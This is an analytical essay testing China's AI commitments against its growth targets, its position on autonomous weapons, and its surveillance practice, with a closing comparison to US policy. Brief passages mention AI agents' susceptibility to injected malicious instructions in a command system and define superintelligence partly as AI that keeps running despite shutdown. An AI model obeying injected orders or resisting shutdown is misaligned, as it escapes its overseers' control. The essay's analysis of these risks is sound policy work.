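A counterargument is that Chinese leaders never promised to slow down. In 2014 Xi described cybersecurity and the spread of information technology as two wings of one body, and the 2023 rules on generative AI give equal weight to development and security. Officials who think this way would not see slowing down as the safe choice, because they believe a poor or technologically dependent China would be easier for its rivals to coerce.

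The reply rebuts the narrow charge of hypocrisy, because Beijing told foreigners that it wanted both speed and safety and tells its own officials the same. The critics also blur the difference between spreading AI and making it more capable. Most of what AI Plus encourages, such as a hospital using an existing chatbot for its paperwork, does little to raise the risk of catastrophe. Agents are the exception, given the CAC's warnings about loss of control.

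A doctrine of balance can justify almost any policy, however, so it means something only if safety sometimes takes priority. It recently did over jobs. On 24 October 2026 the State Council told provinces to keep AI Plus "employment-friendly", according to Colville. Provinces should be "steady and cautious" about the pace of adoption in labour-intensive industries, and assess the risk to jobs before they approve projects likely to cause major employment shocks. Companies may find ways around this, as they have with other laws that protect jobs. Still, the government was willing to qualify its own growth programme over unemployment, which threatens social stability, before it required any comparable check for loss of control of AI.

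Two of the claims China makes abroad fit badly with the targets. One is that safety is a condition of development, which appears in the Shanghai Declaration and in Ding Xuexiang's comparison of safety to a car's brakes. The 70% target is set for 2027, two years before the party's own deadline for a system to supervise AI safety. Unless the regulators finish early, agents will be in wide use before that system is ready. An NDRC official said in early November that China was speeding up new safety standards and would build security into the development process, so the gap may shrink.

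The other is that competition should not be disorderly. According to Graylin, local leaders' superiors judge them on jobs, business growth, innovation and social stability, which gives every city a reason to want its own AI industry. In robotics, the result is a sector that CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, warned in October was overheating. Investors put 93.5 billion yuan into it in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, although running a humanoid robot costs 500,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, far more than most of the workers it would replace. Xi objected to this kind of rush in July 2025, when he asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. His concern seems to have been waste, though, and neither he nor CAICT suggested that the race made AI more dangerous.

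Targets are weak evidence of what leaders would do in a crisis. They are what the government hopes to achieve if nothing goes wrong, and local officials tend to exaggerate how well they are meeting them. A choice between growth and safety would be stronger evidence. For example, regulators might hold back a popular agent in 2027 because it failed a test of human control, even though the country was still short of its 70% target.

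## Military AI and China's position on autonomous weapons

Weapons are a harder test of China's promise to keep AI under human control than growth targets are, because a government that gives up a useful weapon may lose a war, while one that delays a chatbot loses some revenue. If China had renounced such a weapon, that would be some of the best evidence that its leaders mean what they say.

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) select and attack targets without human intervention. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. A drone whose pilot picks each target by remote control is not a LAWS, and some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

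### Support for a ban, with conditions

Governments discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. It has 128 parties, and any of them can block a decision.

China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons in these talks since 2018. Human Rights Watch (2021) and its partners in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of pressure groups, want a treaty that bans the weapons themselves. Under a ban on use alone, a country could still design, build and store the weapons, and would need only an order to start using them.

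In December 2021 China's arms control ambassador, Li Song, presented a position paper on military AI in Geneva. He asked countries, "especially great powers", to show restraint in developing AI weapons, and said that China opposed using AI to seek "absolute military superiority", according to the South China Morning Post. Such restraint limits the leading power most, and Chinese officials probably had the United States in mind.

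China's foreign ministry has since attached conditions to its support for a treaty. The ministry's *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) calls for a legally binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". Its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) specifies that agreement on what counts as a LAWS and on what the rules should cover must come first.

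China had already proposed its own answer. In July 2022 it submitted a working paper to the CCW's group of government experts that divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty could ban, and "acceptable" ones, which each country would regulate for itself. According to China (2022), an unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
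2. No human intervenes in or controls it during the entire task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

The paper proposes banning weapons that have all five characteristics. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time and it must comply with international humanitarian law, the rules that protect civilians in war.

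### A drone that its operator can recall

Suppose an army operator sends a small drone with an explosive charge to search an area of five kilometres by five for mobile missile launchers. The drone compares its camera images with stored ones, and when it finds a match it dives and explodes. Nobody approves the target, but the operator can call the drone back at any point before the dive.

| Characteristic | This drone | Does it have it? |
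|---|---|---|
| Able to kill | Carries an explosive charge | Yes |
| No human control during the entire task | Chooses its own target, but the operator can recall it | Probably not |
| Impossible to stop | The operator can recall it | No |
| Kills regardless of target | Searches only for missile launchers | No |
| Learns beyond expectations | Its software doesn't change during the mission | No |

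The drone has one of the five characteristics for certain and perhaps a second, so China's proposed ban would not cover it. It would probably count as acceptable, even though it selects and attacks targets by itself and so fits the usual definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system.

Suppose the enemy jams the radio link, as armies routinely try to do. The operator can no longer recall or otherwise control the drone, so it has the first three characteristics. The ban still doesn't apply, because the drone lacks the last two. But the drone is no longer acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it "at any time". The working paper doesn't explain how to treat weapons that fit neither category, which could include many real ones.

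The proposal would clearly ban only weapons that have all five characteristics, which is one of 32 possible combinations. Few armies would want such a weapon, because one that killed regardless of its target would endanger the army that launched it, and humanitarian law already prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An army could also avoid the ban by locking the weapon's software before a mission, so that it lacked the fifth characteristic.

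The paper leaves some room for a wider ban, since it describes the characteristics as "not limited to" the five it lists and calls for more specific criteria for autonomy and learning. But if a weapon must have every listed characteristic to be banned, each addition makes the ban narrower. China's model for the treaty, the CCW protocol on blinding lasers, prohibits the use and transfer of those weapons but not their development.

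Other tests would be stricter. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2026), a draft that the CCW experts discussed in August 2026 would have prohibited using LAWS whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Whether the drone passed would depend on where the operator sent it. It might pass over an empty desert, but probably not over a town full of lorries that look like missile launchers. A recall button would make little difference unless somebody was watching closely enough to use it.

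China's diplomats have also used a stricter standard. *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute, finds that China has consistently told the expert group that LAWS must stay under "meaningful human control", which it explains as enough human oversight, judgement and accountability over critical functions, particularly the choice of target. The drone might fail that standard even with a perfect radio link, because no human chooses its target. The working paper requires only that humans be able to stop a weapon, which is a much weaker form of control than deciding what it attacks.

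The definition is also limited to weapons with a lethal payload. This excludes reconnaissance drones, which the paper mentions, and presumably software that recommends targets to an officer, even though such software could greatly influence who dies.

### China's record since 2018

| Date | Occasion | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CCW expert talks | Supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons |
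| July 2022 | CCW working paper | Proposed to ban weapons with all five characteristics |
| November 2024 | Xi's meeting with Biden | Affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | Called for human control of weapon systems and opposed an AI arms race |
| 2026 | Summit on military AI | Declined to join a declaration on responsible use, as did the United States |
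| September 2026 | CCW expert group | Joined a consensus on elements of a possible agreement |
| October 2026 | UN General Assembly committee | Abstained on a call for negotiations |
| November 2026 | CCW review conference | Joined a consensus on two more years of work |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen summit | Agreed with Trump that humans should take part in military decisions, according to the United States |

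The 2024 nuclear statement is the clearest of these commitments, because it covers one kind of decision and both leaders affirmed it. China probably gave up little by making it, since a leader who controls nuclear weapons has good reason to keep the launch decision under human control, whatever he has said abroad. The statement is still useful because each side could otherwise fear that the other had automated its response.

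The white paper of November 2025 is much broader. According to Concordia AI's summary, it calls for "safe, reliable and controllable military applications" of AI, with quality control and ways to respond when something goes wrong. Xi used the same slogan, "safe, reliable and controllable", about civilian AI in both Politburo study sessions, and it would fit almost any properly tested weapon.

China has been less willing to sign texts that other countries draft. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* attributes Washington's refusal partly to its wish to keep a technological lead and room for manoeuvre. China may have similar reasons, but it may also have objected to the venue, since it says the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is the most appropriate forum for discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems.

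Events in autumn 2026 tested China's conditions for a treaty. On 4 September, after three years of work, the CCW's expert group adopted a report by consensus. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chairman, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the agreed elements included a characterisation of LAWS, a requirement for human judgement and control, and measures to reduce risks. China had asked for agreement on a characterisation about ten months earlier. Its delegate welcomed the report but asked only for a "mutually acceptable mandate" for the next step, while Austria's delegate wanted the text to become the basis for treaty negotiations.

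In October a General Assembly committee voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for such negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China abstained along with Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations called China's position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

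China can defend its abstention. The vote took place in the General Assembly, not the CCW, and the experts had agreed on their elements without deciding whether a future agreement should be binding. They may also have left the agreement's scope too open for Beijing. But China had said it wanted a treaty once there was agreement on a definition, so it could have treated September's report as a reason to vote yes.

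The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, but Russia's objection to observers took up the first day. It ended before dawn on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed immediate treaty negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Experts may now recommend whether the instrument should be binding, so a treaty is still possible, as the UN's disarmament chief stressed in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

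Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on The Guardian's, lists China among the states that expressed support for a new protocol, or openness to one, at the conference. "Openness" is vague, but it is still far from the position of Russia, whose delegate had told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing argument for any additional restriction. As long as Russia was certain to block binding rules, China could express openness to them with little risk of having to obey them.

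### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, while the diplomats in Geneva were still arguing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the two leaders' understanding on military AI to CNBC the next day.

He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and "no major military operation" should start without a human, as Reuters quotes him in The Straits Times. If the first statement applied to the drone that hunts missile launchers, a person would have to take part in its decision to dive. The second would probably allow it to attack without one, because a general could order a major operation and leave the individual strikes to thousands of such drones.

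The agreement was not in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, the American state broadcaster. The leaders did issue a joint declaration with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). So they were able to agree on a text about weapons, but either did not try to write one on military AI or could not agree on it.

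Bessent called the understanding one of the trip's major achievements, so he had a reason to make it sound firm. The two governments have no agreed wording, so they can remember the understanding differently, and neither can point to a sentence that the other has broken. Breaking it would have lighter consequences than breaking the 2024 nuclear statement.

### "Intelligentized" warfare and commercial technology

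The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is preparing for what it calls "intelligentized" warfare, in which AI speeds up military decisions. Daniel Remler of the Washington think tank CNAS believes faster decisions could shift the balance in a conflict over Taiwan. His *Red Lines* (2026) places the PLA's goal within a wider policy of military-civil fusion, which the party made a national priority in 2017 to remove the barriers between civilian innovation and the armed forces. The State Council's AI development plan of the same year called for military and civilian users to share AI research with each other.

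In June 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that the use of AI in armed forces was an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University (2026).

The doctrine does not contradict China's diplomacy outright, because an army can decide faster and still leave a human in charge. In practice, though, faster decisions leave that person less time to review each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a targeting team proposes 60 targets an hour and one officer approves each, which gives the officer a minute per decision. If software proposes 600 an hour, the officer has six seconds. Both arrangements would satisfy the stricter version of the Shenzhen understanding, because a human is involved in every decision, but in the second the officer can do little more than approve what the software proposes.

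Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wanted AI so that it could act faster than its adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations if nobody clearly defines which decisions must stay with people. He expected deadly mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Liao acknowledged that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war.

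This makes decision-support software at least as important as drones. China's definition of LAWS does not cover this software, and a general promise of human involvement restricts it only if the human has the time and information to disagree. A more useful promise would set a minimum review time or require a second source for every target. None of the Chinese positions described above includes either requirement.

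It is harder to establish how far the PLA relies on commercial models. Remler argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political room to refuse when the party asks for help, citing the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which obliges organisations and citizens to support intelligence work. That law covers intelligence rather than weapons, so it supports his political argument better than his legal one. He acknowledges that practical difficulties slow the army's adoption of civilian technology. His programme at CNAS aims to secure America's technological edge, and his paper focuses more on what the party could make companies do than on what the PLA has already put into service.

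Beijing expects the most capable agents to have military uses. The export controls it proposed in October 2026 would ban the export of frontier agents for the military. The proposal shows that officials consider such agents worth protecting. It doesn't show that the PLA has any or lets them choose targets.

Commercial models could also cause the PLA problems. Agents based on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those based on American models, according to Remler. If the PLA built one into a command system, an enemy could try to slip in its own orders. Some Chinese military writers raised a related concern in 2023, arguing that Western AI systems carry Western political values and could subtly influence their users.

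### Hedging, propaganda or concern

China's definition is so narrow that a ban based on it would not restrict the PLA. It would not put the United States or other rivals at a disadvantage either, because no major army needs a weapon that nobody can stop and that kills regardless of its target. China benefits from the proposal mainly in diplomacy. It can tell the many countries that want a treaty that it supports a ban, and contrast its position with Washington's.

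The suspicion is more persuasive when applied to the call for restraint, because the leading country would give up more. But a weaker country might sincerely want such a rule to protect itself.

Ordinary hedging by a military power explains more of the record. China supports rules in principle but makes them depend on conditions it helps to define. It prefers a forum where it has a veto, and it abstains when voting yes might commit it and voting no might offend developing countries. The 2022 paper states the motive fairly openly, warning that general prohibitions "may undermine the legitimate defense capabilities of countries". Several American allies hedge too. Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were among the countries that argued in Geneva for a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3.

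China may also have a real concern about losing control of its own weapons, which is narrower than concern for civilians. Remler describes a party that tolerates no independent centre of power, and such a party has good reason to fear a weapon that acts without orders. It would want commanders to be able to stop every system they launch. That is close to the 2022 paper's standard for an acceptable weapon, and it would also explain why the white paper covers quality control and emergency procedures.

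If China's promise of human control comes from concern about command, it would be sincere but limited. A recall button lets a commander call off a mission that has gone wrong, but it does much less to protect a lorry driver whom the drone has mistaken for an enemy. The promise is also easy to keep, because an army that wants to win already has reasons to control its weapons.

The evidence fits hedging and concern about command better than it fits a plan to trap rivals, and the first two motives are compatible. A government that worried about losing control of its weapons but also expected to fight a technologically superior opponent would probably act much as China has, accepting rules against weapons it doesn't want and keeping its options open on the rest. So far China has not publicly given up any autonomous weapon that the PLA would be likely to want.

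### What votes and tenders leave out

China's abstention in October shows what it was willing to put on record, but little about why. It would probably have abstained whether it was hedging, seeking diplomatic credit, or worried about control but opposed to the forum.

Consensus decisions make it even harder to tell what each country wanted. Austria's delegate complained that a few countries had demanded last-minute changes to the experts' text and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The delegate didn't name the countries, so the public record of that meeting doesn't show whether China was one of them.

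Tenders, in which military units publish what they want to buy, are closer to practice than speeches are. They can show that a unit is interested in drone swarms, for example, or a language model that summarises intelligence reports. But a unit may cancel the purchase, or buy one prototype and never use it. The most sensitive projects are also the least likely to appear in public, so a count of published tenders could overstate the share of office software and understate the share of weapons.

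Even a complete list of purchases would not show how much control people keep over the weapons. The same swarm can wait for an operator to approve each target or attack by itself, and the difference may be a single software setting. Which it does depends on its operators' orders and training, which outsiders are unlikely to see before a war.

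## People-centred AI and surveillance

There is better evidence on how China's government uses AI on its own population than on how its army uses AI, because police software is easier to examine than weapons. Police use the software every day and buy much of it through public tenders, and human rights researchers have obtained a copy of one app. This evidence is relevant to Chinese diplomats' claim abroad that AI should be centred on people.

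### What the phrase means in Chinese

China's 2023 initiative on AI governance uses the phrase 以人为本 (*yi ren wei ben*), roughly "taking people as the root". Xi Jinping's predecessor, Hu Jintao, made it an official slogan in 2003, when the party wanted officials to focus less on growth alone and more on rural incomes, health care and pollution. Xi more often uses 以人民为中心 (*yi renmin wei zhongxin*), "putting the people at the centre". *Ren* can mean a single person, but *renmin* means the people as a political body, which the party claims to represent.

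In this sense, a government is people-centred if it makes people better off and keeps order. In July 2026, Xi asked all countries to take a "people-centered approach" and then immediately spoke of "shared prosperity and common security". Li's report of the speech does not mention individual rights.

European and American readers will probably take the phrase to include rights that a person can use against the state, such as the right to challenge a police decision before an independent judge. China signed the main treaty on such rights, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1998 but has never ratified it.

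China's 2023 initiative makes "respecting the rights and interests of humanity" a condition of AI development, alongside the security of society. But these rights belong to humanity as a whole rather than to individuals who might bring a complaint. Domestic guidance is even more restrictive. According to China Media Project, a body involved in drafting the national standard helped write sample chatbot test questions that treat advocating human rights as a possible threat to state power.

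### A police app in Xinjiang

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang, in China's north-west. After several violent incidents, including a 2014 market bombing in the regional capital, the authorities began a "Strike Hard Campaign" against terrorism. According to Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), credible estimates put the number of people in "political education" camps at up to one million.

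Human Rights Watch had obtained an app that officials used to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the region's main surveillance systems. Cure53, a Berlin security company, took the app apart to see what it told officials to do. The process worked roughly like this:

1. Cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and officials on home visits supply data, which the system links to each person's identity card number.
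2. The system looks for anything it treats as abnormal, such as unusually high electricity use, a phone registered to someone else, or a journey outside a person's home area without police permission.
3. It sends an "investigative mission" to an official's phone.
4. The official questions the person or the family, and records details such as bank accounts and the use of any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp.
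5. The official reports whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation.

Little of this requires advanced AI. Much of the system seemed to consist of simple rules, for example that an official should investigate a driver who is not the car's registered owner. The central system also received data from facial recognition cameras, but Human Rights Watch could not tell how much it used more sophisticated analysis.

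The researchers had no password and did not connect to the police servers, so they did not see real cases or how the central system worked. They reconstructed some pages from the source code alone. The app therefore shows what officials were told to look for, but not how many people they detained because of it. It fits what former residents had said in interviews about officials' questions, and a person who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

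The version they examined dates from November 2017, and it is unclear whether police still use the app. Xinjiang's government said in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated". In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, but Beijing rejected that conclusion.

### AI in policing and the courts

Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) provide more recent evidence in *The party's AI*, a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. They used tenders, company filings, police announcements, state media and more than 100 job advertisements for online censors. They also showed chatbots 200 politically sensitive images and found that several Chinese models censored pictures as well as text.

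AI now does much of China's online censorship. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell censorship tools to smaller companies, which makes it cheaper to obey the rules. Job advertisements suggest that the companies still need people to make cultural and political judgements.

In policing, the same system is often used for both harmless and repressive purposes. The "City Brain" in Pudong, a district of Shanghai, tracks 150 indicators, including emergency calls and waste disposal. It had at least 290,000 cameras by 2021, according to Western media. In 2023 one town in the district ordered software to spot illegally parked cars and "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms". The tender did not specify what sort of gathering would set off an alarm. Since 2025 many police bureaus have announced that they use DeepSeek's models, for example to predict risks or send out officers.

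The evidence from the courts is relevant to human control as well as to rights. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court told all courts to develop AI systems by 2025, but said AI would never make rulings. Shanghai already had its "206 System", which advises on whether to arrest a suspect and how dangerous the suspect is. Two academics with inside access found that such assessments used more than 50 variables, including occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the recommendation, but did not fully disclose the data, the algorithm or its accuracy.

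Shanghai's prosecutors also use a system that recommends sentences. If it recommends prison and a prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor must give reasons and fill in an approval form for a superior. A human still decides, but rejecting the system's recommendation takes more work than accepting it.

Ryan and colleagues also found that the state is developing, and in some cases testing, AI that monitors public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Commercial models handle these languages too poorly for such monitoring, and companies have little reason to improve them for such small markets, so the state is providing the resources. It would be unlikely to do so unless officials wanted the monitoring, so these systems are better evidence of intent than a general-purpose camera network.

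The study's main weakness is that police forces and suppliers have reasons to exaggerate. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge this and did not check the claims in detail, so some of the systems may work badly or hardly exist. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the study. Ryan and colleagues also argue that AI's harm in China is "engineered by design", whereas in democracies it usually comes from neglect. Their argument is convincing for a tool that monitors Uyghur speech, but less so for AI in courts generally, since Brazil's courts have developed or adopted more than 140 AI programs to deal with their own backlogs.

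### What OpenAI found in its users' requests

AI developers sometimes learn of officials' plans when the officials ask a chatbot for help. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes several ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. One user, probably connected to a government body, wanted a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The model would compare transport bookings with police records and warn the authorities when people it classed as high-risk were travelling. Another user wanted promotional material for a tool that would search foreign social media for political, ethnic and religious content.

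Like the Xinjiang app, the Uyghur proposal concerns people's movements. It came eight years after the version of the app that Human Rights Watch examined. But the user asked only for a proposal, and OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had built or used either tool. OpenAI called its findings a limited snapshot of individual users.

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on a ChatGPT account linked to a person in Chinese law enforcement. The user's requests described "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, called such operations "large scale, resource intensive and sustained"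 in Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot inspect the accounts. It also has a commercial and political interest in contrasting its own "democratic AI" with China's. The campaigns exposed in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) include one against new American data centres, which OpenAI needs. But OpenAI's records never include officials who use a Chinese model on a police server, so they understate how much Chinese officials use AI.

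Nimmo told CNN that the party had been watching its population long before AI, and that officials now hoped the technology would make them "a little bit better" at it.

### Does facial recognition reduce unrest?

Most of this evidence shows what the authorities want or buy. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tried to measure what happens afterwards. The four economists matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government contracts, and identified 7,837 Chinese companies that produce facial recognition.

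| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Do police buy more facial recognition after unrest? | Yes. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation led to 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter |
| Does it reduce later unrest? | Yes. One standard deviation more of the technology weakened the effect of weather that favours unrest by about a quarter |
| Do the suppliers innovate more? | Yes. They produced about 10 more software products within two years of a first contract, an increase of 48.6% |

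A standard deviation measures how much a figure typically varies. For unrest, it was about 18 events per prefecture (the administrative level between province and county) per quarter, well above the average of 2.4. By the study's figures, 18 extra events would lead to roughly 0.7 extra police contracts, compared with an average of 1.7.

The economists used the weather to test whether facial recognition reduces unrest. Simply comparing places with more and less of the technology would not show this, because the police buy it where they expect trouble. Local weather affects whether people protest on a day when protests are breaking out elsewhere, and the police cannot control it. Weather that favoured unrest increased it by less where the police already had more facial recognition. AI bought by schools, banks and hospitals made no significant difference, which suggests that the result does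 not simply reflect better-run or more modern cities.

The evidence for a political motive is the timing of purchases, since no contract states one. A police force that buys cameras after a riot may also want to catch looters. Using the weather to estimate the effect of unrest on purchases gave about 0.35 to 0.38, but this depended partly on how the software randomly split the data, and the median across 100 versions was 0.24. The main analysis also left out contracts signed by provincial governments, which make up almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, so it is probably least informative about the region where surveillance has been harshest.

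The data on contracts end in 2019, before the pandemic and before language models came into use, but a later episode fits the same pattern. During the protests against Covid-19 lockdowns in 2022, according to Ryan and colleagues, police visited and warned people who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers at the scene. The economists do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, but their results suggest that surveillance and growth support each other. Police contracts after unrest led companies to write more commercial software as well, and tripled the likelihood that they would start to export, though from a low base.

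### Privacy rules and their exemptions for the state

China has real privacy law. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, governs the handling of personal data, although Ryan and colleagues list it among the laws that compel AI providers to censor. It treats facial and other biometric data as sensitive and gives people the right to see, correct and delete what a company holds on them. It also applies to state bodies, but with looser requirements.

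| | A company | A state body |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Needs it, unless another legal ground applies | Does not need it for its legal duties |
| Telling people | Must explain what it collects and why | May stay silent if telling them would impede its duties |
| Cameras in public places | Only for public security, with clear signs | The same |
| Penalty | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of yearly turnover | An order to correct the fault, and discipline for the officials responsible |

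State bodies may collect only the data their legal duties require. But the police have broad duties, and no independent regulator checks whether a particular system exceeds them. The CAC, which coordinates enforcement, is part of the party's system of control.

The CAC and the police ministry issued rules on facial recognition, which took effect in June 2025. An organisation may not make a face scan the only way to verify someone if another method would work. It may not install facial recognition in hotel rooms, changing rooms or public toilets, and it must register with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. In other public places, facial recognition must be necessary for public security, which is the purpose the police would give for using it. The rules exempt companies that use faces to develop the technology or train algorithms.

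These protections can work against companies. A law professor in Hangzhou sued a wildlife park that wanted to scan his face at the entrance, and in 2021 an appeal court ordered the park to delete his data. But a Uyghur who wanted a travel record deleted would have to ask the same police who were watching him.

### Public safety and public opinion

Beijing replies that surveillance protects people. In 2017, a magazine of the People's Daily told readers that "20 million cameras are protecting you". In Hangzhou, a police system recognised a fugitive in the street, and officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The government said in 2019 that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Safety from violence is also a human right, and people who have lost a relative to a bomb or a child to kidnappers have good reason to value such systems.

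It is harder to show that surveillance has made China safer. China's official murder rate is among the lowest in the world, but it began to fall well before cities installed facial recognition. Human Rights Watch found that many, if not most, of the behaviours monitored by the surveillance system in Xinjiang had no clear link to terrorism.

Even an accurate system would put many innocent people under suspicion if it searched a whole population for a rare danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in 10,000 of Xinjiang's 13 million Turkic Muslims is planning violence, or 1,300 people. A system that flags 90% of them and 1% of everyone else would flag 1,170 people planning violence and about 130,000 who are not. More than 99% of the people it flagged would be innocent. So many false alarms might be tolerable if a flag led only to a brief check, but in Xinjiang some of the people flagged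 ended up in camps.

Surveys suggest that many Chinese people accept surveillance in return for its benefits. *Between Security and Convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) surveyed 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, Britain and the United States. Acceptance of facial recognition was highest in China and lowest in Germany. Many Chinese respondents may simply have found the technology useful, for example for payments.

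People do not always answer such questions candidly. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found that more than 90% of respondents said they supported the party when asked directly. Support fell to between 50% and 70% in a "list experiment", in which people report only how many statements on a list they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. People probably hide less about facial recognition, which is a less dangerous subject than the party, but they may still be guarded about police cameras because the question is close to one about the police.

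People also cannot weigh what the media do not report. Xu, Kostka and Cao found in 2022 that Chinese students became less supportive of the social credit system, a set of official ratings and blacklists, once they learned that the state could use it for repression. Surveys showing that many people find facial recognition convenient or reassuring do not establish that people would accept all its uses if they knew about them. Even majority approval would not settle whether those uses are acceptable when a minority bears most of the harm.

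### Broken promise or different meaning

For most of the country, the gap between China's surveillance at home and its statements abroad comes mainly from a difference in meaning. Beijing promised AI that serves people's welfare and keeps society safe, and the party thinks a system that finds fugitives, clears traffic and warns police about a crowd does that. Foreigners who took "people-centred" to include a right to protest unobserved assumed a promise that China had not made. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* argues that the definition of AI safety should include protection from governments. China has not accepted that definition, so its surveillance is a reason to reject its idea of safety but does not prove that China disbelieves that idea.

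The surveillance in Xinjiang is not people-centred even in the Chinese sense of the term, because detaining people for lawful behaviour does not serve their welfare. Many, and perhaps all, of the practices in the app also appear to violate Chinese law, according to Human Rights Watch. The 2023 initiative requires respect for rights and interests as well as security, which weakens any defence that the practices kept the majority safe. If the evidence from 2017 to 2019 is right, China was doing the opposite of what it later asked of others. The state's work on monitoring Uyghur speech suggests that it has not abandoned the aim of that surveillance.

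The operation against Japan's prime minister conflicts with a more specific statement in the 2023 initiative, where China opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. If OpenAI identified the user correctly, someone in Chinese law enforcement tried to do this two years later. One account does not prove that the leadership approved the plan, but the status reports on other operations make it unlikely that the user was acting alone.

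## The same test applied to the United States

A gap between China's words and actions reveals more about China if other governments don't have the same gap. The United States is the best comparison. It has the leading AI developers, it signed the Bletchley Declaration with China in 2023, and it does not license chatbots according to their political answers. If the United States also relies mostly on voluntary promises to manage catastrophic risk, China's lack of binding tests reveals little about China in particular.

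### What Washington says

In February 2025, 15 months after Bletchley, the United States refused to sign the closing statement of an AI summit in Paris. Vice-President JD Vance said there that the AI future "will not be won by hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025, *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*). Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China in President Biden's White House, said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the Trump administration took AI safety more seriously only after Anthropic briefed it on what the company's Mythos model could do.

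On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House wanted a term that captured the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the release of "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that can keep running when a human tries to shut it down. So American officials now have a term as ambiguous as *anquan*. The change of term required almost nothing of the government, so it is weak evidence of either concern about AI safety or indifference to it.

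### A repealed order and a voluntary accord

Biden's executive order of October 2023 did more about catastrophic risk than any binding Chinese rule does. It required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences. It also told agencies to write guidelines for testing models by attacking them and to assess the threat from AI-assisted weapons.

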